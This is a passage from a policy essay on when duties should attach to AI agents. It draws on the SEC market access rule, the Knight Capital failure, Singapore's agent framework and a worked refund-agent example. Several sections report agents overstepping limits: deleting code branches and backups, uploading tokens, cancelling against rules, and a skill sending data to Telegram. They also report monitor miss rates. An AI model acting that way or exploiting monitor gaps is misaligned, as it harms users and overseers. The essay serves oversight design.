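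Permissions change only occasionally, so they suit duties that a firm performs once, such as setting a spending limit. Actions happen far too often for a firm to do that much work each time, but they suit quick checks. Test results build up over weeks, so they suit occasional changes to the limits.

Triggers are better combined in sequence. The permission creates a duty to have checks, every action passes through those checks, and the agent's record raises or lowers their thresholds. If any single trigger imposed every duty instead, connecting the payment system would require the shop to have a person approve all 12,000 daily calls. If a duty applied only when every trigger was present, an agent with a good test record could refund $20,000 without anyone reviewing it. US stock markets have had a rule with much of this sequential structure since 2011.

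### The market access rule

Only registered brokers and dealers can be members of a US stock exchange, so everyone else trades through a member. By 2010 many brokers let customers such as hedge funds send orders electronically under the broker's identifier. In some cases the orders bypassed the broker's systems and nobody checked them before they reached the exchange, an arrangement known as "naked" access. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these markets, cited an estimate that naked access made up 38% of daily share trading. The broker was legally responsible for those trades but might not know about them.

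The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced Rule 15c3-5, explains why speed made this dangerous. A trading program could place 1,000 orders a second. If it malfunctioned and kept ordering 300 shares at $20, and no one noticed for two minutes, it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million. In September 2008, erroneous orders from a single participant caused Google's shares to drop 93% at one point.

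Access triggers the duty under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), which applies the rule to any broker or dealer that can trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private venue that matches buyers and sellers). Some firms wanted the SEC to cover only naked access, where the risk seemed greatest. The SEC refused because a typing error or software fault can happen whether a broker trades for itself or for a customer.

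The duty applies to every order. Before an order reaches the market, the broker's software must reject it if:

- it would take the customer or the broker past a pre-set credit or capital limit;
- its price or size looks wrong, or it seems to duplicate another order;
- the broker or customer may not trade that security;
- it fails any other legal condition that applies before an order goes in.

A size and price check should catch someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 and types 2 shares at $2,000. The software applies the credit limit to orders sent, because a fast program can build up a huge exposure before anyone tallies the completed trades. A broker that gives a customer a $1 million limit across five exchanges may set $200,000 at each, but it can't move unused credit from one exchange to another. A shop with several agents issuing refunds could divide a daily cap among them in the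 same way.

People choose the limits, receive immediate reports of completed trades, and review the whole system at least once a year, but they don't approve each order, which would be impossible at 1,000 a second. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The SEC sets no figures for the limits but expects each broker to base them on the customer's finances and trading patterns, and to adjust them as those change. Evidence therefore has a smaller role than in a full combination of triggers. A broker can raise a reliable customer's limit, but the customer's orders must still pass the checks, however good the record.

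The broker must also have "direct and exclusive" control over these safeguards. It may buy software from another company, but that company must be independent of the customer whose orders the software checks. Otherwise, the SEC reasoned, the customer would in effect be policing itself. By the same principle, an agent should not be able to edit its own refund cap.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, about a year after the rule took effect, one of its systems spent 45 minutes buying and selling shares that neither Knight nor its customers wanted. Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, describes the incident in detail. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

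The system was a router called SMARS, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to different markets. Knight had written new SMARS code so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that morning. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and had not retested Power Peg afterwards.

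In late July, a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. No one else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. When the market opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short (without owning them) about $3.15 billion of others.

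Knight had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once the market opened at 9:30, technicians tried to diagnose the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began to run Power Peg too.

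The SEC found several controls missing:

- Knight checked orders before they entered the router, but did not compare what came out with what had gone in.
- The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no software stopped orders when the account passed it.
- The main risk monitor relied on people watching a screen that did not display the limits and that fell behind when trading was heavy.
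- Staff had no procedure telling them when to disconnect a faulty system.

Knight had reviewed its controls, but badly. In its first assessment, it mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 a trading desk mistakenly used leftover test data to generate live quotes, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not look more widely at how it stopped erroneous orders. In March 2012 its chief executive signed a certificate without noticing a drafting error. It said that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when the rule required him to certify that the controls did comply.

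Knight paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to examine its controls. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The failure supports the SEC's choice of a broad trigger. The orders came from ordinary retail customers and went through a broker's own router, so a rule confined to naked access would have missed them. It was also clear that Knight owed the duty, but Knight still did not carry it out well. The SEC dates the violations from July 2011, more than a year before the loss, but brought its case only after the loss. The firm's own annual certificate was evidently a poor way to find the gap. An inspector who fed a faulty order into a test copy of the router would have had a better chance of finding it.

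Knight's $2 million limit may be the most useful warning for people who deploy agents. The firm had written the limit down and senior staff saw the positions growing, but it had no mechanism to enforce the limit. A refund cap that exists only in an agent's prompt has the same weakness.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government advises companies to put such limits in software. The country's digital ministry (MDDI) launched its framework for agents in January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) presents the framework as guidance. Companies don't have to follow it, so none of its triggers creates a legal duty. IMDA published version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

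The framework begins with the risk of a proposed use, which depends on how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. IMDA lists factors for each:

| Factor | Affects | Lower-risk example | Higher-risk example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tolerance of error | Impact | Summarising internal meetings | Carrying out financial transactions |
| Sensitive data | Impact | Public information only | Customers' personal data |
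| Reach into external systems | Impact | Internal or isolated tools | Sending data to other companies' services |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Reading a database | Changing it, or operating any screen |
| Reversibility | Impact | Scheduling meetings | Emailing outsiders |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Following a set procedure | Choosing every step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Listing action points from a transcript | Applying a subtle data-sharing policy |
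| Exposure to external systems | Likelihood | A trusted internal knowledge base | The open web |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | An agent built in-house | A vendor's agent that reveals little about how it works |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent in a fixed sequence | Several agents that hand work to each other |

The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the last two factors are new in version 1.5. External systems count twice because an agent can send data to them and take in hostile text from them. Most of the impact factors concern what the agent can reach and do, so a company can assess them before launch. IMDA gives no weights or cut-off scores, so two companies could reasonably rate the same agent differently. The shop's agent would rate high on most of the impact factors because it handles money and personal data, and it sends emails to outsiders.

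After assessing the risk, a company should limit it by design. Besides least privilege, IMDA recommends that an agent follow a written procedure where one exists and that the company prepare a way to take the agent offline. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department and recorded in a central list. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. This rule does not stop a colleague with less access from using the same agent, and IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems do not handle agents that serve several people well.

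A company can at least measure an agent's effective reach directly. City Developments, a Singapore property company, had the consultancy Knovel Engineering log in to its internal agent through seven accounts with different rights, covering four areas of the business. The testers asked indirect questions about information that each account should not have access to, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue, and compared the answers with those that authorised users received.

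IMDA prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt, particularly for higher-risk actions. A company should block a tool, or make it read-only, instead of telling the agent not to use it. If steps must happen in a certain order, the company should build that order into the workflow. Prompts tend to differ from one user to the next, and IMDA warns in its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, that an agent may bypass or "forget" them.

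Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, combines permission limits with action checks in its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, what expenses it may accept and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action against those terms and blocks anything outside them. The agent works with reference codes and never sees salaries or bank account numbers, so a planted message can't make it reveal them. As under the SEC's rule, someone sets the limits in advance and a machine applies them to each action. The case study gives no figures on errors or blocked payments.

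Fixed rules don't work for every risk. When Google and Singapore's government tested an agent that filled in applications for social assistance, it often included personal details that the application did not need. It sometimes treated all the information it had as required. Software can easily block a tool, but it can't easily determine which facts about a person are relevant to a form. IMDA accepts the use of prompts and checks by other models where a risk is hard to define.

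Beyond these limits, IMDA recommends checkpoints where a person must approve the next step. It suggests these for high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions, and suggests letting users add others, such as for any purchase above an amount they choose. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For a plan with many steps, it may be better to let the reviewer edit the plan than to have them accept or reject it whole. For the riskiest actions, the company can require a written reason.

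### Project and action in CodeBuddy

Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy combines the two kinds of trigger in its approval settings. The defaults depend on the type of action, and the agent must ask before edits, commands and network requests. Outside tools are subject to allow, ask or deny rules, and a newly connected tool server must also pass a trust check the first time the agent uses it.

Users and organisations can then change the defaults for each project according to what the project can access. A prototype with no production credentials may justify fewer approvals for routine edits. The same edits warrant a stricter setting if the project holds passwords or sensitive data, or connects to live systems. A mistaken line that wastes a developer's afternoon in a prototype could stop customers from paying if it were in a payment system.

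CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language when it asks for approval. For a command that backs up a database, users read that the agent will copy and compress the data, save it under today's date and leave the original unchanged. Without such explanations, users who can't read the commands couldn't meaningfully approve them.

One weakness is that the person who sets the prompts may also be the one who finds them annoying. Another is that a prototype might gain a production credential but keep its relaxed settings. A combined rule could address the second problem by cancelling those settings when the credential is added, so that the agent goes back to asking until someone reclassifies the project.

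### Letting evidence move the limits

IMDA also recommends widening an agent's use gradually. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, introduced two coding agents in October 2025. At first, only its own employees could use them, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tool servers. GovTech used this phase to watch for problems and build central logging. It has begun extending the agents to other agencies, and outside contractors will follow. Utah's acne pilot relaxes supervision in a similar way.

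The drug company MSD ties autonomy to safeguards as well as evidence. It sorts agents into five levels based on their permissions, the data they handle and the human oversight they get. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, while those at higher levels get an architecture review and further testing where appropriate. MSD will not enable the higher levels until it has software that enforces its policies while the agents run.

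Evidence should also be grounds for tightening the limits. IMDA advises companies to define in advance what will prompt a new review, including a model update, a modified tool, a new kind of work, or a drop in performance. Larger changes should get fuller reviews.

### A draft rule for the shop

A combined rule for the shop's customer-service agent might look like this, with figures chosen only for illustration:

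| Moment | What starts the duty | What the shop owes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | The agent can read strangers' messages, open customer records or payments, and act on the outside world | Name a responsible manager, test what the agent can reach, cap its payment credential, and rehearse switching it off |
| Action | A database read | Software returns only the signed-in customer's records |
| Action | An email | Software blocks it unless every record read in the session belongs to the recipient |
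| Action | A refund of up to $500 to the original card | Software checks it against the price paid and logs it |
| Action | A refund above $500 | A clerk approves it first |
| Action | A refund to a different card | Software refuses it and refers the customer to a clerk |
| Action | More than 50 refunds in an hour, or more refunds than complaints | Software suspends the payment credential |
| Incident | An automatic suspension, a disclosure to the wrong person, or wrongful refunds above $1,000 in a day | Stop the agent, repair the harm, report it, and find the cause |

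The access row uses Meta's three properties, so an agent that only answers questions about opening hours would fall outside the rule. If someone later connects that agent to customer records and lets it send email, the duties begin before the new connection goes live. To test the agent's reach, a tester would sign in as one customer and try to obtain another's order, much as Knovel did with its seven accounts.

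The suspension row is a response to what happened at Knight. The shop averages about 17 refunds an hour, so 50 in an hour would be well outside the normal range. Comparing refunds with complaints serves the same purpose as comparing the orders that leave a router with those that entered it. The software must suspend the credential automatically, because a clerk who tries to diagnose the problem first may take 45 minutes, as Knight's staff did.

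The threshold would start at zero and rise to $500 only after the agent passed a test. At first, a clerk would have to approve all 400 refunds each day, which takes about three hours and twenty minutes at 30 seconds each. If the clerk found no wrongful refunds among the 6,000 checked in the first 15 days, the shop could be reasonably confident that the error rate was below one in 2,000 and could raise the threshold. A single mistake would extend the trial to roughly 9,500 refunds, or 24 days. If the shop changed the underlying model, the threshold would return to zero until the agent passed a new test.

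The $30,000 daily cap on what the agent can refund alone should stay even if the agent has a good record with ordinary customers, because the cap guards against attackers. The check on emails should also stay, because it takes almost no resources to run.

After an incident, the shop would first suspend the agent's credentials and have staff complete any unfinished refunds by hand. It would preserve the logs, tell the affected customers and the suppliers of the agent and the payment service, and notify regulators where existing law requires it. The manager would then look for the cause and for the same gap elsewhere, which Knight failed to do after its test-data loss. A clerk would approve every refund until the repaired agent passed its tests. One mistaken $40 refund would not trigger this response, but it would count in the agent's error record.

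Rules for regulated activities, such as credit law, would continue to apply alongside this one.

### Cost, overlap and blame

Small businesses could reasonably object to the cost. In 2010 the SEC estimated that the average firm would spend $16,000 and 200 hours setting up systems to comply with the market access rule, then $20,500 and 175 hours a year. One commenter expected outside maintenance to exceed $1 million a year, and another said suitable systems would cost more than $2 million a year. The SEC agreed that some firms would face costs on that scale, but thought far more already had most of the controls and would pay very little.

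The SEC's *Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Extension* (2025) now estimates 160 hours a year at about $448 an hour, plus the same $20,500 for hardware and software, or roughly $92,000 per firm. Most brokers can afford that, but it could put a kettle shop out of business. The SEC also conceded in 2010 that the rule might limit some smaller firms' automated trading. Its estimate of the number of firms covered has since fallen from 1,375 to about 500, though compliance costs are only one possible reason.

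The shop's costs should be much lower if its suppliers build the checks. A payment company can program a refund cap and an approval step once and offer them to every shop it serves. Industry representatives told the SEC that outside providers could make the necessary adjustments for many smaller brokers in two or three days. The shop would still pay for about 50 hours of a clerk's time during the 15-day trial, and ten minutes a day afterwards. A regulator could also exempt agents with very little access, but it would be a mistake to exempt firms just for being small, because a shop with three employees can hold 50,000 customers' addresses.

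Duplicated checking is a fair complaint when several companies handle the same action. Brokers raised it in 2010 about the firms that exchanges use to send orders to another market with a better price. A broker has already checked those orders, so the SEC excused the routing firms from most of the market access rule. It still required them to screen for erroneous and duplicate orders, because a router can introduce its own mistakes, as Knight's later did. The exception is tied to Rule 611, which the SEC has since proposed to rescind. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that the proposal includes matching amendments to the market access rule.

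Under this approach, the shop could rely on the payment company to check a refund's amount. The shop would still have to check whether the customer was owed the money, because the payment company can't know that. A single record can also serve more than one rule. The SEC let brokers put the chief executive's certificate in the same document as a similar one that their industry regulator requires. Similarly, one log of the agent's actions could serve both this rule and data-protection law.

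Deciding who is responsible is harder. The market access rule makes the broker with access responsible for every order sent under its identifier. That broker may assign certain compliance checks by written contract to another broker that knows the end customer better, but it can't assign the financial limits, and it stays responsible for the whole system. The New York Stock Exchange supported holding the broker with access responsible, partly because an exchange needs a specific party to pursue and can't investigate who is behind each order.

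The shop is the closest equivalent to Knight, since it holds the payment account and decides what the agent may reach. Holding the shop responsible would give a customer with a missing refund one place to complain. But Knight wrote the faulty software, held the market access and bore the loss, whereas the shop probably bought its agent and can't inspect the model. The SEC also lets brokers assign duties only to other registered brokers, whom it can discipline, while companies that sell customer-service agents usually don't hold a similar licence that a regulator could revoke.

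A fair rule would therefore need to put some duties directly on the vendor, such as disclosing known failures, providing logs and warning customers before it changes the model. The shop would remain responsible for the access it grants and for acting on those warnings. If the law doesn't impose these duties on the vendor, the shop has to negotiate them into its contract, and a small customer may not have the bargaining power to do so. IMDA advises companies to consider another product, or to give the agent less to do, if a vendor doesn't provide adequate logs or narrowly limited credentials.

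## How well each trigger picks out the dangerous cases

Under the draft rule for the shop, a clerk approves refunds above $500, while software checks emails against the records the agent has read. Those choices are based on guesses about where the harm lies. Calculating precision and coverage can test such guesses. The figures below for the company and the shop are invented.

### Forty agents out of 200

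Suppose a company runs 200 agents, and 40 of them meet a permission test such as having all three of Meta's properties. Over a year, six agents cause a serious incident, and five of them are among the 40.

- Precision is 5 ÷ 40, or 12.5%.
- Coverage is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%.

The company assesses eight agents for every dangerous one it finds, and it misses one of the six dangerous agents. The test is still informative, because an agent that meets it is 20 times as likely to cause an incident as one that doesn't (5 in 40, compared with 1 in 160).

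A company would find it hard to measure these numbers once the rule was in force, because assessments that worked would prevent some of the five incidents and make the test look less precise than it is. The company would have to compare the results with an earlier period, or record what each assessment found and fixed.

### Fifty calls out of 12,000

Now suppose that two of the shop agent's 12,000 daily calls are harmful. One is a refund above $500 that the customer was not owed, and the other is an email that discloses another customer's data. The shop could check different sets of calls:

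| Calls checked | Number per day | Harmful calls caught | Precision | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All emails and refunds | 1,400 | 2 | 0.14% | 100% |
| Refunds above $500 | 20 | 1 | 5% | 50% |
| Refunds above $500, and emails sent after the agent has read someone else's record | 50 | 2 | 4% | 100% |

Checking only large refunds gives the best precision but misses the email. Adding 30 emails lowers precision slightly and doubles coverage, which is clearly worth it. Most of those emails are innocent, for example because a customer asked about a gift that someone else had ordered. Picking out those 30 emails requires a path policy. Checking the remaining 1,350 emails and refunds finds nothing more.

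These results depend on the harmful refund being large. If an attacker learns the threshold and asks for $480, the 50 checks catch only the email, so precision falls to 2% and coverage to 50%.

The permission test's 12.5% can't be compared directly with the 4% for the 50 checks, because the 12.5% is a share of agents over a year, while the percentages in the table are shares of calls over a day. The permission test requires 40 assessments a year for the whole company, while the action rule requires 18,250 checks a year for one agent. If the shop's agent caused a serious incident, it would count as a correct hit for the permission test, even though more than 99.9% of its calls are harmless.

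Dangerous cases are also much rarer among calls than among agents. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, uses a measure that separates this rarity from the quality of the test. The likelihood ratio is the share of dangerous cases a test flags, divided by the share of harmless cases it flags. It determines precision as follows:

precision ÷ (1 − precision) = likelihood ratio × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

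The permission test flags 83% of the dangerous agents and 18% of the harmless ones (35 of 194), so it is about 4.6 times as likely to flag a dangerous agent as a harmless one. The action rule's 50 checks cover both harmful calls and 0.4% of the harmless ones (48 of 11,998), so it is about 250 times as likely to check a harmful call as a harmless one. The action rule is far more selective, and its precision is lower only because the base rate, the share of all cases that are dangerous, is lower for calls (one in 6,000) than for agents (three in 100).

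If 1% of cases are dangerous, a test must be at least 99 times as likely to flag a dangerous case as a harmless one for half its flags to be right. For the shop's calls, it would have to be nearly 6,000 times as likely. Precision of a few per cent may therefore be a good result for an action rule, and a law that required 50% would rule out almost every workable rule.

### Why test figures look better than real ones

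Precision also falls as harm becomes rarer, even if the rule stays the same. If the shop had two harmful calls a month instead of two a day, its 50 daily checks would still catch both, but precision would drop from 4% to 0.13%.

The share of abnormal cases in a test set matters when someone reads a vendor's results. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of software that inspects an agent's tool calls for signs of an attack or other abnormal behaviour. Where the test sets mixed normal and abnormal cases, between 16% and 86% of the cases were abnormal. Real companies presumably see a far smaller share. The researchers also tested their own detectors. One ranked an attacked session above a clean one 88% of the time, but if attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, only 7.6% of its alerts would be right,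 or about one in 13.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) shows the same gap for ordinary failures by airline and retail agents. In its test data, 87% of the runs had failed, and the detector's precision (the share of flagged runs that had failed) was at least 97%. If the detector were set to flag 10% of successful runs, its precision would be 25% when one run in 20 failed and 6% when one in 100 did.

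Precision also depends on the harmless cases. In the study by Abbasi and colleagues, changing only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks moved precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. A precision figure means little without the assumed rate of harm and a description of the harmless cases.

### Errors in actions that change data

The shop's calculation left out 10,600 database reads on the assumption that reading does little harm. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) provides some evidence for this. It examines whether all of an agent's steps contribute equally to failure.

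The researchers used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. They divided each agent's steps into those that change data, such as cancelling a booking or issuing a refund, and those that only gather information. For each run, they measured how far the number of steps of each kind differed from the number in a successful reference run. They then used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors affect the odds of an outcome, on 297 to 690 runs for each combination of model and task type.

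| Model | Tasks | Cut in odds of success per extra deviation in data-changing steps | Cut per extra deviation in other steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 87% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Retail | 55% | 2% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | 91% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | 92% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 96% | 19% |

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. Cutting those odds by 55% would lower its success rate to 64%, and cutting them by 96% would lower it to 14%. The largest effect for information-gathering steps was a 19% cut, which would lower the success rate only to 76%. Three of the six effects for those steps were small enough that they could be due to chance.

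The gap is large and appears in all three models, but the study measured failed tasks, not harm. An agent fails if it books the wrong seat, but also if it does nothing. The result is probably also somewhat circular, because τ-bench scores a run largely by whether the database ends up in the right state. An unwanted change makes that state wrong almost by definition, but an unnecessary look-up doesn't alter it, so an agent that reads a medical record without good reason could pass.

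The method also counts steps without regard to their contents. If an agent cancels the wrong booking, the number of changes is still correct and the deviation is zero. The regression therefore supports paying more attention to data-changing steps as a group, but a regulator can't use it to identify which of those steps are dangerous.

That group made up 14–18% of all steps. Cuadron and colleagues had a simulated user confirm each of these steps before it ran. On a corrected version of the airline tasks, this raised Qwen3-Thinking's success rate from 58.0% to 68.7%, and adding a reminder of the airline's rules raised it to 78.7%. Stronger models gained less. With all the safeguards on, GPT-5 rose from 78.9% to 82.0% on the airline tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 82.3% to 81.0% on the retail tasks. These are 2025 models, so the benefit for current models could be smaller.

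A rule covering every outgoing call and every call that changes data amounts to the first row of the shop's table. It is a sensible starting point, but the shop needs to narrow it much further.

### Irreversible actions

A narrower rule could require checks only for irreversible actions. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, about 8,000 of nearly one million tool calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible. If that share and the share of data-changing steps held for the same agent, the narrower rule would require roughly one-twentieth as many checks.

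The 0.8% measures volume and doesn't give the precision of such a rule, because the study did not establish how many of those 8,000 calls were harmful. The study also sampled individual calls, so a coding agent that edits hundreds of files counts for much more than an agent that sends one payment. Anthropic could not tell real actions from simulated ones, and some of the riskiest-looking calls seemed to come from security tests.

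Irreversibility would be a poor trigger for the shop. A rule that covered only irreversible calls would require checking all 1,000 daily emails to find one harmful disclosure, and would miss the wrongful refund because the shop might be able to recover the money. Its precision would be 0.1% and its coverage 50%.

Reading data can be risky too. Anthropic had Claude score the risk of groups of similar tool calls from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, above the 3.6 for deploying fixes to live web applications. These scores are a model's rough judgments, but they fit the point that a disclosure can cause harm without changing any data. A rule that exempts reads should therefore make an exception for sensitive records.

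### How precisely the rule is written

The wording of an action rule can matter as much as its subject. Beno (2026) tested this in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, using 2,643 invented tool calls by coding agents. Beno's company is building a policy gate, in which a small, fast model scores each proposed call against written rules such as "permanently deletes data". Two large language models labelled the calls, and Beno reserved 1,108 for the final test.

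With one-sentence rules, the eight best models found 85–90% of the hazards, but they also interrupted 12–32% of harmless actions. Each rule rarely misfired by itself, but the gate applied 23 of them to every call, and one false alarm was enough to stop the call. Adding examples and counterexamples to each rule raised the share of hazards one model found from 89.3% to 98.2% and cut the share of harmless actions it interrupted from 30.6% to 4.8%.

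Even a 4.8% false alarm rate would be too high for an agent with the shop's volume, because it would stop about 570 harmless calls a day. The rate on ordinary traffic might be lower, because the test included harmless calls designed to look dangerous, such as a rehearsal of a deletion. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, Anthropic reports that the automated check in its coding agent wrongly flags 0.4% of real traffic and misses 17% of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. At the shop's volume and rate of harm, that would give about 48 false alarms a day and 3% precision, close to the result of the 50 checks. Both checks were built for coding agents, so the comparison is rough.

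### How many permissions go unused

A permission test works well only if some agents have a dangerous permission and others don't. Research on unused permissions suggests that this often isn't the case, because organisations grant far more access than anyone needs.

Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.4 million workers with 3.6 billion permissions in business software, or about 1,500 each. Over 90 days, the workers used 4% of these permissions. They opened 9% of the sensitive data available to them. Oso also found that 31% of workers could modify or delete sensitive data.

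Oso sells software for controlling permissions, so it benefits from a low number. Part of the gap comes from people who barely use the software, since Security Buzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance* reports that workers who took any action used 17% of their permissions. But the method can also overstate use, because it counts the right to read sales records as fully used if someone with access to 500 records opens one.

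These figures are for people, but Parkinson and colleagues collect some for software, which is closer to agents. In one vendor's study of cloud systems, accounts used 1% of their permissions. Another study found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more access than they needed. Agents often inherit the same accounts, though none of these figures measures what share of their permissions agents use. Oso cites research by the security company CyberArk in which 45% of enterprises applied the same privileged-access controls to agents as to people.

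Suppose the company with 200 agents let most of them use staff logins, so that 180 met the permission test instead of 40. The test would then cover all six dangerous agents, but its precision would fall to 3.3%, barely above the 3% the company would get by picking agents at random. Removing unused permissions first would make the test much more useful.

How well a permission trigger picks out dangerous cases also depends on which permission it uses. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) classified 177,436 publicly available agent tools for the UK AI Security Institute. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads that went to tools that can change something, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65%. A trigger based on whether an agent can change things would soon cover most agents. A trigger based on payment tools would be narrower, since 1,578 of the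 19,388 tool servers that Stein verified (about 8%) could make payments.

But narrow tests miss more cases when agents have general-purpose tools. An agent that controls a web browser can pay on a shop's website without a payment tool. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads over the same period. A permission test should therefore treat browser control and the ability to run any code as permission to do everything they make possible.

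### From having access to using it

Some agents don't use dangerous access even when someone asks them to. In one task in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a user asks the agent to cancel an appointment although the rules prohibit it. All 16 systems had the cancellation tool. Ten tried to use it at once, three tried after further requests, and three never did.

A test-result trigger could separate the three from the 13. The split between them is strong evidence that agents with equal access differ, but because it comes from a single task, it is weak evidence about any particular agent. Test results may also transfer badly. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one benchmark and tried them on another, and none did better than chance. One of these detectors had been nearly perfect on the second benchmark when trained on data from it.

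Agents can also overstep without anyone asking. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,312 published "skills", bundles of instructions and code that people add to agents. One skill was supposed to graph the user's working hours from local records, but it also told the agent to collect the user's command history and send data to an outside Telegram account. The researchers flagged 8,328 skills whose actions did not fit their stated purpose. They then ran these on sample tasks with the suspicious action removed, and confirmed that 6,590 did more than the task allowed or required.

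By that standard, comparing actions with a stated purpose had a precision of 79%. This is far above the shop's 4%, but Wu and colleagues were looking for excess access in software bundles, which is much more common than harm in single calls. They also found that the same action can suit one request and exceed another, which limits the precision of any fixed list of dangerous permissions.

A regulated-activity trigger has a different weakness, which is that most software development and other IT work falls outside the usual lists of regulated activities. Stein found that such work accounted for 67% of published tools and 90% of server downloads. The incidents that Anthropic describes from its own offices also fall outside those lists. In them, agents deleted shared branches of code, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computer cluster and tried to alter a live database. The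 trigger may well be good at catching unfair credit decisions, which is its purpose, but it would probably miss most accidents like these.

### Frequent small harms and rare catastrophes

The precision a rule needs depends on the stakes. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) argues that, in preventing fraud, more false alarms can be justified for a phone call before a large transfer than for a block on routine calls. A check saves money if its precision, multiplied by the loss each correct flag prevents, exceeds its cost. If a clerk's check of a refund costs 25 cents, checking $40 refunds saves money only if more than one in 160 is wrong. For $640 refunds, the threshold is one in 2,560.

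An action trigger works best for frequent small harms because it can single out a few of the shop's 400 daily refunds, which a permission trigger can't do. The shop also sees enough wrongful refunds to learn whether its $500 threshold is right, and it can survive the ones it misses in the meantime.

Catastrophes are different, partly because they are too rare for anyone to measure precision. Suppose each of the company's 200 agents has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of destroying records worth $50 million. The company would expect one such event every 50 years, so its incident log would be almost no help in identifying the dangerous agents. The company would have to choose which agents to assess by looking at what they can reach. The expected loss is still $5,000 per agent per year, so a $2,000 assessment that prevented even half of it would be justified despite a precision of 0.01%.

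Timing is another reason to start with permissions. Beno cites a report of a coding agent that destroyed a company's production storage and every backup in nine seconds. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that a checkpoint after a payment, a message or a change to a record comes too late to count as consent. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents that they checked for safeguards, only six made clear where the checkpoints were, and only two clearly described how to recover from a wrong action. Companies may have safeguards they don't publish, but an outsider can't rely on them.

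An action gate avoids this delay, and deleting a storage volume is easy enough to recognise. But a gate that misses 17% of dangerous actions would have an 84% chance of letting through at least one of ten independent attempts. An agent with no route to the backups would fail however many times it tried. That is a strong reason to base the duties for catastrophic risks on effective reach, and to remove the access wherever the agent can work without it.

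Some agents can't do their jobs without a dangerous permission. One that manages backups, for example, has to delete old copies to free up space. The company could keep one recent copy outside the agent's reach and have software refuse any deletion that would leave fewer than three others.

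## Whether each trigger can be enforced

A company that lets an agent delete old backups relies on software to refuse any deletion that would leave too few copies. An inspector can check that the software does so by attempting such a deletion on a test system. Other duties are harder to check because the inspected company holds the evidence or nobody recorded it.

### What an inspector could check

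| Trigger | Before deployment | While the agent runs | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permission | The agent's tools, credentials and limits | Whether services refuse calls beyond those limits | Records of who changed a permission, and when |
| Action | The written rules and the place where software applies them | Whether a test call that should wait does wait | Logs, compared with other companies' records |
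| Regulated activity | The licence, the advertising and the stated purpose | What the agent offers an inspector posing as a customer | Complaints and decisions about customers |
| Test result | The test report and the version tested | Whether the same version is running | The error rate in real use |

Licences are the easiest to check. The FCA keeps a public register of authorised firms, so anyone can look a company up. But an unlicensed company whose budgeting app has begun to arrange loans won't appear on it. To find that company, the regulator has to read advertisements, follow up complaints or try the app.

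A test report takes more work to check. The inspector has to compare the model version, prompt and tools in the report with those now running. The shop may not know its model version if the vendor updates the model remotely. The inspector should also rerun some of the tests, since the developer may have written the report.

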